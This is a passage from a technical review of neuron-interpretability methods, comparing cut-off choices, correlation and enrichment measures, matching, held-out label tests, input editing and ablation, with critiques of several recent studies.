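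Earlier studies had used only the highest 0.5% of activations. La Rosa and colleagues widened this range in steps to 50% for 100 randomly chosen neurons. As the range widened, colours became more common among the labels and objects less common. When they started from the lowest activations above zero instead, ranges of the same size produced a different mix of labels. They conclude that neurons respond to different concepts at different levels of activation.

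The IoU itself probably accounts for part of the shift towards colours. Even for a neuron that responds to nothing in particular, its activations overlap with every concept to some extent, and the overlap depends on how much of the image area the concept covers:

| Area the concept covers | IoU by chance, top 0.5% | IoU by chance, top 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.005 | 0.167 |
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.010 |

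The common concept's chance score is only about 1.5 times that of the rare one with the narrow range, but 17 times as high with the wide range, so a common concept will often score highest there unless the neuron responds strongly to a rare one. La Rosa and colleagues rejected size as an explanation for the shift because regions marked as colours and regions marked as objects have similar areas on average. But the IoU adds up the area over the whole dataset, and a colour like black probably appears in many more images than any one kind of object. La Rosa and colleagues also found that neurons in untrained networks received mostly colour labels at every level of activation.

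Their comparison between high and low ranges of the same size is better evidence that a neuron's response changes with its activation, because both ranges have the same chance score. D doesn't favour common concepts in this way, since an unrelated concept has a D near zero however common it is. A study that varied q and labelled neurons by D might therefore find a smaller shift towards colours.

Two more recent papers report that their results hardly depend on a cut-off, but neither tested whether a neuron's label changes with q. In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) represent a neuron by the k image patches that activate it most, then find the 16 neurons in an earlier layer that contribute most to its activation on those patches. They varied k from 30 to 190 out of roughly 2,500 patches, so q ranged from about 1.2% to 7.6%. At every k, an average of at least 14 of the 16 neurons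 were the same as at k = 50.

Cao and colleagues' conclusion that their results are independent of k is slightly too strong. In ResNet50, one of the two networks they tested, the overlap fell steadily from 15.6 neurons at k = 60 to 14.0 at k = 190. We should also expect some stability because the 190 patches include all of the original 50. And the same earlier neurons could contribute to the response even if its description changes from crosswalks to zebras, particularly if they detect stripes.

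Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, always describe a neuron from its 20 most activating images, but they varied a filter that removes neurons without a clear preference. A neuron passes if its 99th-percentile activation is at least β times its median activation, and they tried values of β from 4 to 12. To score the descriptions, they generated images from them and measured what share activated the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original images did. The average share stayed between 85.6% and 86.3%.

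This shows that the filter's exact setting matters little to their score. However, they discarded the descriptions that scored below the initial average and recalculated the average from the rest, which could hide some of the filter's effect. They used 20 images throughout, so the result doesn't show what would happen with the top 1% or 10% of the dataset.

### Using more than one cut-off

The most direct remedy is to calculate D at several values of q and plot the results. This can distinguish neurons that look identical at a single cut-off. Here are two with the same D at q = 10%:

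| q | Gradual response, correlation 0.5 | Perfect detector of a concept in 6.8% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 25% | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The detector's D stays at 1 until q reaches 6.8% and then halves each time q doubles. D declines much more slowly for the gradual response. If the curves for two features cross, as they would for crosswalks and zebras, the feature that activates the neuron most strongly is different from the one that activates it more often. A logarithmic scale for q makes the small values easier to see.

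The plot should also show how large D would be by chance at each q, since D rises as q falls even for an unrelated feature. With 10,000 inputs, the average chance value is about 0.02 at q = 50% and 0.12 at q = 1%. An analyst can find the values for a particular dataset by repeatedly shuffling the activations and recalculating the whole curve.

Plotting the curve makes it tempting to report the q that gives the best result. If an analyst tests one feature at four cut-offs and keeps the most significant result, the chance of a false finding rises from 5% to somewhere between 5% and 20%. It stays below 20% because the larger groups contain the smaller ones.

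To avoid this, the analyst can fix q before looking at the results. For numerical features, any q from 20% to 33% is reasonable. For concepts, q should be close to the frequency of the rarest concept of interest, as long as this leaves enough inputs in each group. With both kinds of feature, the analyst can fix two cut-offs, such as 25% and 1%, and correct for having used both.

Another approach is to divide the whole ranking into bands and examine the feature in each. With ten equal bands and a correlation of 0.5, the feature's average would be 0.88 standard deviations above the mean in the top band, then 0.52, 0.34, 0.19 and 0.06 in the next four. The bottom five would mirror these values below the mean. A U-shaped response would give high averages at both ends, and a concept that occurs mostly at moderate activations would have its highest averages in the middle bands.

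Using bands addresses Preacher and colleagues' criticism that extreme groups hide any relation that isn't a straight line. They also make it easier to see whether a high D comes from a steady trend or from a few inputs at the top of the ranking.

La Rosa and colleagues also cover the whole range, but they use a clustering algorithm to sort a neuron's non-zero activations into five bands of similar values and find a label for each band. They prefer this to bands with equal numbers of activations, because a percentile boundary can split the activations for one concept between two bands. The concept may then go unnoticed in both, or it may become the label for both and hide other concepts. However, clustering produces bands that differ in size from neuron to neuron, which makes measures like D harder to compare.

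Across 128 neurons in a ReLU layer of the image network ResNet18, the lowest band received the sort of label that an untrained network also produces, usually a mixture of colours, 93% of the time. The figure was 37% for the next band, 1% for the middle band and 0% for the top two. In a layer without ReLU, where activations can be negative, it was 95% for the middle band and 5% at each end. This fits the earlier point that the inactive inputs of tanh and gated neurons lie near zero, not at the bottom of the ranking.

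Some neurons became more specific as the activation rose, such as one that responded to streets in every band, but in increasingly particular settings. Another had unrelated labels in different bands, including windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of the neurons polysemantic over the full range, whereas an earlier study that considered only the highest activations found 31%. They warn that these judgements are subjective. Their criterion is also much stricter, because the labels of all five bands must be related for a neuron to count as non-polysemantic.

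The lower bands also matter to the network's output. Masking the activations in the lowest band changed 9.7% of the network's predictions, and masking any one of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. Masking the highest 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%. The ranges contain different numbers of activations, so these percentages don't show how much each activation matters, but they are a good reason not to treat everything below the top group as noise.

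### Measures without a cut-off

Rank correlation uses every input, so it has no cut-off fraction q. The analyst ranks the inputs by activation and again by the feature, then calculates the correlation between the two sets of ranks, called Spearman's coefficient. It runs from −1 to 1 and, like D, depends only on the order of the values. For weak relations between bell-shaped variables, it is about as precise as an ordinary correlation calculated from 91% of the inputs, while comparing the top and bottom 27% is about as precise as one calculated from 81%.

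Rank correlation measures only a general tendency to rise or fall, so it is zero for a perfectly symmetric U-shaped response. It is also low for rare concepts, because most of the ranking has nothing to do with them. A neuron that ranked all 50 images with a concept above the other 9,950 would have a rank correlation of only about 0.12 with that concept. The AUC comparing its activations on images with and without the concept would be 1, so AUC is the better choice for concepts.

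Biologists have a method for a very similar problem. In gene set enrichment analysis, they rank thousands of genes, for example by how differently active they are in healthy and diseased tissue, and ask whether a set of related genes gathers at one end of the list. Applied to a neuron, the method goes down the ranking of inputs from the highest activation to the lowest and keeps a running sum. If M of the N inputs contain the concept, the sum

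- goes up by 1/M at each input with the concept, and
- goes down by 1/(N − M) at each input without it.

The sum starts and ends at zero, and the score is its largest distance from zero, with the sign kept. Suppose the concept is a brightness of at least 7. Eight of the twenty photographs are that bright, so each of them adds 1/8 and each of the other twelve subtracts 1/12. The sum reaches 0.67 after seven photographs, peaks at 0.71 after nine, and then declines to zero.

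The size of this score equals the KS distance between the activations of inputs with and without the concept, if no activations are tied. The score alone therefore doesn't show how common the concept is among the top inputs, but the position of the peak shows how far down the ranking the concept remains more common than elsewhere. In the earlier example, outdoor scenes filled the top 10% of the ranking and then appeared at random, so the sum would climb to 0.20 at the 10% mark and then fall.

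The path of the sum can also reveal a response at both ends. Suppose half the texts about places are at the top of a gated neuron's ranking and half are at the bottom. The sum rises to 0.5, falls to −0.5 across the middle, and returns to zero. Comparing the top and bottom groups would give a D of zero for this concept at every q.

Biologists often use a weighted version in which genes with more extreme scores change the sum more. Weighting each input by its activation would similarly give the strongest responses more influence, but a few extreme values could then dominate the score. The unweighted version avoids this because it depends only on the order of the activations, not their sizes. It is also easier to compare between neurons.

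## Checking that the neuron responds to the feature itself

Suppose a neuron's top and bottom groups differ in brightness, with a D that is far above chance and stays high at several values of q. The analyst would like to conclude that the neuron responds to brightness, meaning that its activation would change if a photograph became brighter and nothing else about it changed. That conclusion needs four more premises, and D can be high even if any of them is false:

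| Premise | How it can fail | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No other measured feature explains the difference | Bright photographs also show more sky, and the neuron responds to sky | Compare photographs with equal amounts of sky |
| No unmeasured feature explains it | The neuron responds to snow, which nobody measured | Edit the photographs |
| The dataset resembles the inputs the conclusion is about | Brightness and sky go together only in daytime photographs | Use another dataset |
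| The analyst did not pick brightness because it happened to differ in these photographs | Brightness had the highest D of many features | Use new photographs |

A permutation test can't establish the first three. Shuffling the activations breaks every link between the neuron and the photographs, so a D for brightness that comes entirely from sky will still pass. Comparing with an untrained network doesn't help either, because it tests whether training produced the response.

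### Matching on a correlated feature

In the earlier example, the neuron ranks 10,000 photographs exactly by brightness, and brightness has a correlation of 0.8 with the amount of sky. At q = 10%, D for sky is 0.97, so an analyst who had measured only sky would confidently call this a sky neuron.

Matching removes the error by comparing photographs that are equally bright. The top and bottom tenths can't be matched directly, because every photograph in one is brighter than every photograph in the other. Instead, the analyst can sort all the photographs by brightness and cut the list into 100 bands of 100. Within each band, the 50 photographs with the higher activations go into one pool and the other 50 into a second pool. The two pools then have almost the same distribution of brightness. Doing the same with bands of equal sky gives the last row below:

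| Comparison | D for brightness | D for sky |
|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom halves of the whole dataset | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Pools matched on brightness | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Pools matched on sky | 0.41 | under 0.01 |

Brightness explains the neuron's activation better than the amount of sky does. The neuron still separates bright photographs from dark ones when they contain equal amounts of sky, but among equally bright photographs, the amount of sky no longer differs between the top and bottom activating ones by more than chance.

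Matching works only as well as the analyst can measure the feature. For example, if the neuron weights the centre of the photograph more heavily, the analyst's brightness score might have a correlation of 0.9 with the brightness the neuron uses. After matching on that score, D for sky would still be about 0.23, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the neuron responds to sky as well. Matching is also difficult when two features are nearly identical. If sky and brightness had a correlation of 0.99, matching on sky would leave a D of only 0.09 for brightness, which would be hard to detect in a small dataset.

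Sometimes the dataset already contains the cases that separate two explanations. *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders* (Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic, 2025) describes a latent that was active on only three molecules, all reported to act on opioid receptors. The three molecules also share a chemical substructure, but the latent was inactive on 247 other molecules that contain it, so the substructure can't be the whole explanation. With only three active molecules, many other explanations remain possible, including some unrelated to opioid receptors.

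### Testing a label on new inputs

An analyst who searches many features will find one that seems to fit by chance. With 100 inputs in each group and 20 features unrelated to the neuron, the largest D is typically about 0.20. If the analyst tested that same feature on new groups of 100, D would average 0.12, the level expected by chance. This gap grows as the analyst tries more features.

In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Hitzler and colleagues searched about two million possible labels for neurons, then tested the labels they selected on new images. They studied the 64 neurons in a late layer of a network that classified photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as streets and kitchens. They set the boundaries of each neuron's high and low groups at 80% and 20% of its maximum activation. For neuron 1, which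 had a maximum of 10.90, the boundaries were 8.72 and 2.18.

They used concept induction, a form of logical reasoning, to find labels that separate the two groups of images. The labels came from a hierarchy of classes based on Wikipedia, and people had already marked the objects in each image. Each label's coverage score was the share of images it sorted correctly. The best label for neuron 1 was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994.

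Fourteen of the 64 neurons were never active. The best label for each of the other 50 had a coverage above 0.96, partly because the groups were unequal in size. If five images pass the upper boundary and 1,000 fall below the lower one, a label that fits no image has a coverage of 0.995.

Dalal and colleagues tested the labels by using each one as a search term on Google Images. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the images it returned activated the neuron. Only 20 of the 50 labels passed. "Paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, yet none of its 87 new images activated the neuron.

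They had set aside a fifth of the new images for a final test of the 20 confirmed labels. For each label, a Mann–Whitney test compared the neuron's activations on that label's images with its activations on the images for the other 19 labels:

| Neuron and label | Label's images that activated it | Other images that activated it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "cross_walk" | 91% | 29% | below 0.00001 |
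| 48, "road" | 100% | 74% | below 0.00001 |
| 18, "slope" | 91% | 69% | 0.02 |
| 0, "building" | 81% | 73% | 0.10 |

"Building" was the only label to fail. It had passed the earlier step because that step did not account for how often other images activated the neuron. After a Bonferroni correction for the 20 tests, "slope" and "footboard, chain" would fail too, leaving 17 of the 20 labels. The test results imply an AUC of only about 0.56 for "building" and, depending on how the calculation treated ties, between 0.83 and 0.89 for "cross_walk".

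The paper defines "activated" as reaching 80% of the neuron's maximum, but the medians suggest that its percentages count every activation above zero. For neuron 1, the 80% threshold is 8.72. If 91% of the crosswalk images had reached it, their mean activation would have been at least 7.98, but the paper reports 4.17. A later version of the study, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, gives the same percentages without the 80% threshold. The Mann–Whitney tests use only ranks, so this problem doesn't affect them.

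Testing a label on new images rules out a chance fit to the original ones, but the neuron may still be responding to a correlated feature. Many of the images for other labels showed objects such as shower stalls and teapots, so almost any street feature would distinguish the crosswalk images from them. Some of the images for other labels that activated neuron 1 came from searches for "central reservation", "road, car" and "fire hydrant". The neuron may therefore respond to roads or road markings in general, and a better test would compare street photographs with and without a crosswalk.

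The list of labels also contained only objects. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron could respond to lines, shapes, contrast or colour instead. If neuron 1 responds to parallel white stripes, "cross_walk" may be the closest label the method could give.

Before settling on 80% and 20%, they had tried four other ways of drawing the boundaries:

- at least 50% of the maximum against everything below 50%
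- at least 50% against exactly zero
- anything above zero against exactly zero
- at least 80% against everything below 80%

They found little difference, and the same 19 neurons passed the 80% mark in all four cases. However, they used an earlier network that they had not fully trained, and each label was a list of 50 terms. The comparison included only images retrieved for a neuron's own label, so a neuron that is active on nearly every image would have passed under any of the rules. The result is therefore weak evidence that the choice of boundary doesn't matter.

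The later version also tested labels from GPT-4 and CLIP-Dissect. GPT-4, which received lists of the objects in the two groups, produced labels that passed the final test for 25 neurons, compared with 19 for concept induction, but those 25 shared only 12 labels. CLIP-Dissect, which matches images with common English words, produced passing labels for eight neurons.

In *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025) applied the same approach to a network that sorts news stories into four topics. They took the words most typical of a neuron's strongly activating stories, removed those that were also common in the low group, and turned the rest into labels. GPT-4 then wrote 20 sentences containing each neuron's concepts and 20 without them. Of 53 labels, 31 passed the 80% rule on the first half of the sentences, 25 of those passed again on the second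 half, and 23 were significant in a Mann–Whitney test.

Most of those 23 have the same test result, a z-score of −3.78. With ten sentences in each group, that value means every sentence with the concept activated the neuron more than every sentence without it. But in the same table, two of the ten sentences with the concept did not activate neuron 1, and one of the ten without it did. These results can't both be right, so the repeated passes on new sentences are better evidence than the p-values.

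The labels also mostly restate the topics the network was trained to recognise. Seven of the 25 are variations on Iraq, Baghdad and the Gaza Strip, and another seven are about games and leagues. A sentence containing the word "league" usually also differs from other sentences in topic, so the neuron could be responding to either. Comparing its activations on sports stories that mention a league with those on sports stories that don't would show whether the narrower label is justified.

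### Changing the dataset

The analyst can also catch chance findings by splitting one dataset in half, finding a label in the first half and testing it in the second. This doesn't catch correlations peculiar to the dataset, because they are present in both halves. To catch those, the analyst needs a dataset in which the features are correlated differently.

For the brightness neuron, sky has a signed D of +0.97 at q = 10% in daytime photographs, where the correlation between sky and brightness is 0.8. In a collection of night scenes and lit rooms, photographs with more sky might tend to be darker. If the correlation there were −0.3, the signed D for sky would be −0.42. The neuron is the same in both collections, and D for brightness is 1 in both. A feature whose D changes sign between datasets is unlikely to be what the neuron responds to.

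For neuron 221 in BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues found three lists that are harder to interpret: one featured songs, one dates, and one objects taken from pockets. The neuron could respond to all three, and each could be common in only one dataset. The sentences could also share a property that nobody named. Or the patterns may be weak evidence about this neuron in particular, since random directions produced equally convincing lists.

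Ranking the sentences from all three datasets together can narrow this down. Every dataset has a top 10%, even if it contains nothing the neuron responds to strongly. If the Quora questions fill the top of the combined ranking and the highest-ranked sentences from novels are near the middle, the neuron responds only weakly to the pattern in the novels. Raw activations can be compared across the datasets because they all come from the same neuron.

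Combining datasets can also produce a large D for a feature the neuron doesn't respond to. Quora questions are short and end in question marks, so a neuron that ranks them highest will have a large D for both features, whatever it responds to. The analyst should therefore also calculate D within each dataset, because a difference that appears only in the combined ranking may come from differences between the datasets.

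### Testing a description on the whole range

New inputs and datasets don't help much if people judge a description only by the highest activations. In *Beyond Top Activations* (CVPR 2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across all inputs, with people deciding whether the concept was present.

Asking people about every image is expensive. An earlier version, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), estimates a cost of about $600 to check one description of one neuron, with three people judging each of 50,000 images. A small random sample is a poor substitute because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a random sample of 90 images has only a 9% chance of containing it.

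Oikarinen and colleagues therefore chose images by importance sampling. They used an image-and-text model called SigLIP to estimate whether each image contained the concept, and favoured images where this estimate and the neuron's activation were both far from average. An image that was ten times as likely to be chosen counted a tenth as much in the result, so the uneven selection did not bias it. This method reached the same accuracy with about a thirteenth as many images.

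The people judging the images also make mistakes, and in one trial they were wrong about 13% of the time. For a concept present in 50 of 50,000 images, that would produce about 6,500 false reports and 43 true ones. Combining judgements with Bayes' rule reduces the effect of these errors by accounting for how rare the concept is. If a concept has a 1% chance of being present and two people both report it, the probability that it is present is only 31%. This method cut the number of judgements needed by about a factor of three.

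The 2025 version compared five ways of describing neurons, using 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers. The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of 0.19 even when restricted to a single concept per neuron. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.16, and INVERT and two methods based on language models each averaged about 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues think Linear Explanations did better because it uses the whole range of activations, while several of the other methods describe only the highest activations and give descriptions that are too specific.

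Linear Explanations' lead may also be partly due to SigLIP, which it used to choose its descriptions, because some of the scores used SigLIP's guesses when combining people's judgements. When the calculation instead assumed the same prior probability for every image, the lead over CLIP-Dissect shrank from 0.04 to 0.03. All the methods had low correlations, partly because of errors in people's judgements, but these results suggest that a short description usually accounts for a small part of what a neuron does.

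A correlation over the whole range is still only observational evidence, and the correlation between sky and the brightness neuron's activation would also be high. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate three levels of claim: that two things occur together, that changing one changes the other, and that a change would have altered the outcome in a particular case. Evidence for one level is not enough to establish the next, and comparing groups of inputs, however carefully, only provides evidence for the first.

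### Editing the inputs

To reach the next level, the analyst can change the feature in an input and run the network again. This is easier than most experiments in science, because the network gives the same result each time and every input can serve as its own control. Here is what might happen with one photograph and the brightness neuron:

| Photograph | Brightness | Share of sky | Activation |
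|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 60% | 0.90 |
| Sky replaced by an equally bright wall | 8 | 0% | 0.90 |
| Original, darkened | 4 | 60% | 0.42 |

Replacing the sky has no effect, while darkening the photograph halves the activation. The same procedure can reveal features missing from the analyst's table. If painting out a crosswalk lowers the activation and painting plain white stripes on a wall raises it, the neuron probably responds to stripes. Some automated methods already work this way. MAIA, from the comparison above, lets a language model edit or generate images while it looks for a description.

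Edits can cause changes that the analyst didn't intend. Painting out a crosswalk leaves a smooth patch with visible edges, and the neuron might respond to those. A control edit, such as painting out a patch of the same size elsewhere on the road, shows how much of the effect comes from editing itself. Some features can't be changed separately. For example, raising an image's average pixel value also makes it brighter.

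The effect of an edit also depends on the starting image. If a ReLU neuron is inactive because its weighted sum is −3, an edit that raises the sum to −1 leaves the output at zero. The analyst should therefore also check the sum before the activation function, and should test both removing the feature from images that activate the neuron and adding it to images that don't. The two tests may give different results. A neuron that needs both a road and stripes will respond less when the stripes are removed from a street image, but adding stripes to a kitchen image may have no effect.

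Simulated magnets allow much cleaner edits. Moving the spins to random positions leaves the magnetisation unchanged but destroys any pattern in their arrangement. If a neuron's activation stays about the same, the neuron follows the magnetisation, and if the activation changes a lot, the arrangement matters.

### Removing the neuron

Ablation changes the neuron and leaves the input alone. Mummaneni and Sajjan (2026), in *Hidden Unit Interpretability in RBM Quantum States*, used it on networks that represent small rings of quantum spins. In these rings, neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions. The network, a restricted Boltzmann machine, gives every arrangement of spins a number called an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude determines how likely the arrangement is. Each hidden unit contributes one factor to the amplitude:

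factor = 2 cosh(b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ)

Each s is +1 for an up spin and −1 for a down spin. Cosh is smallest at zero and grows quickly in both directions, so a unit makes an arrangement more likely when the unit's weighted sum is far from zero. Ablating the unit removes its factor.

For a ring of four spins, Mummaneni and Sajjan compared the weights of each of eight hidden units with an alternating pattern of −1 and +1. Units 3 and 5 matched it best. Removing unit 3 caused an error of more than 50% in the ring's energy, and the alternating pattern in the spins disappeared. Removing unit 5 also changed the energy, but by less. Mummaneni and Sajjan attribute unit 3's stronger effect to its larger weights.

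A simplified example shows why two units with the same preference can differ so much in importance. Unit A has the weights 1, −1, 1, −1, unit B has half of each, and neither has a bias. For an alternating ring, the sums are 4 and 2, or −4 and −2 if every spin is reversed. For a ring with all spins up, both sums are 0. The two units rank every ring in the same order, so comparing their top and bottom groups would give identical results. But unit A makes the amplitude of an alternating ring 27 times that of the ring with all spins up, while unit B makes it less than four times as large. Ablating each unit would show this difference.

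A neuron can also affect the output without responding to any feature. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on every input and feeds the output through a weight of 2. Its inputs can't be ranked because they all produce the same activation. Setting the neuron to zero would still lower the output by 10, while fixing it at its average would change nothing.

Editing inputs tests what activates a neuron, and removing the neuron (ablation) tests how it affects the output. If ablating a supposed crosswalk neuron makes the network worse at recognising streets, the network uses the neuron for that task, but the neuron could still be responding to kerbs. A more informative test compares the effect of ablation on street photographs with and without crosswalks. A larger effect on those with crosswalks would support the claim that the neuron passes on information about them.

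This connection is easier to see in the output of some networks. The chemistry model that Cohen and colleagues studied can turn its internal description of a molecule back into a molecule. They identified a latent associated with carbonyl groups, in which a carbon atom has a double bond to an oxygen atom. Setting it to zero before the model rebuilt the molecule replaced the carbonyl group with a chain of carbon atoms and left the core of the molecule the same. The change matched the label closely, though they illustrate such edits with only a few molecules and three latents.

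Removing one unit at a time also misses what several units do together. In the spin rings, no single unit reproduced the alternating pattern when the others were removed, not even unit 3 or unit 5. For larger rings, Mummaneni and Sajjan called a unit important if removing it individually changed the energy or the correlations between spins by more than 30%. They then removed all the other units at once. With 16 spins, the remaining units gave an energy within 2.4% of the full network's, but with 8, 12 and 20 spins the errors were 28%, 49% and 114%.
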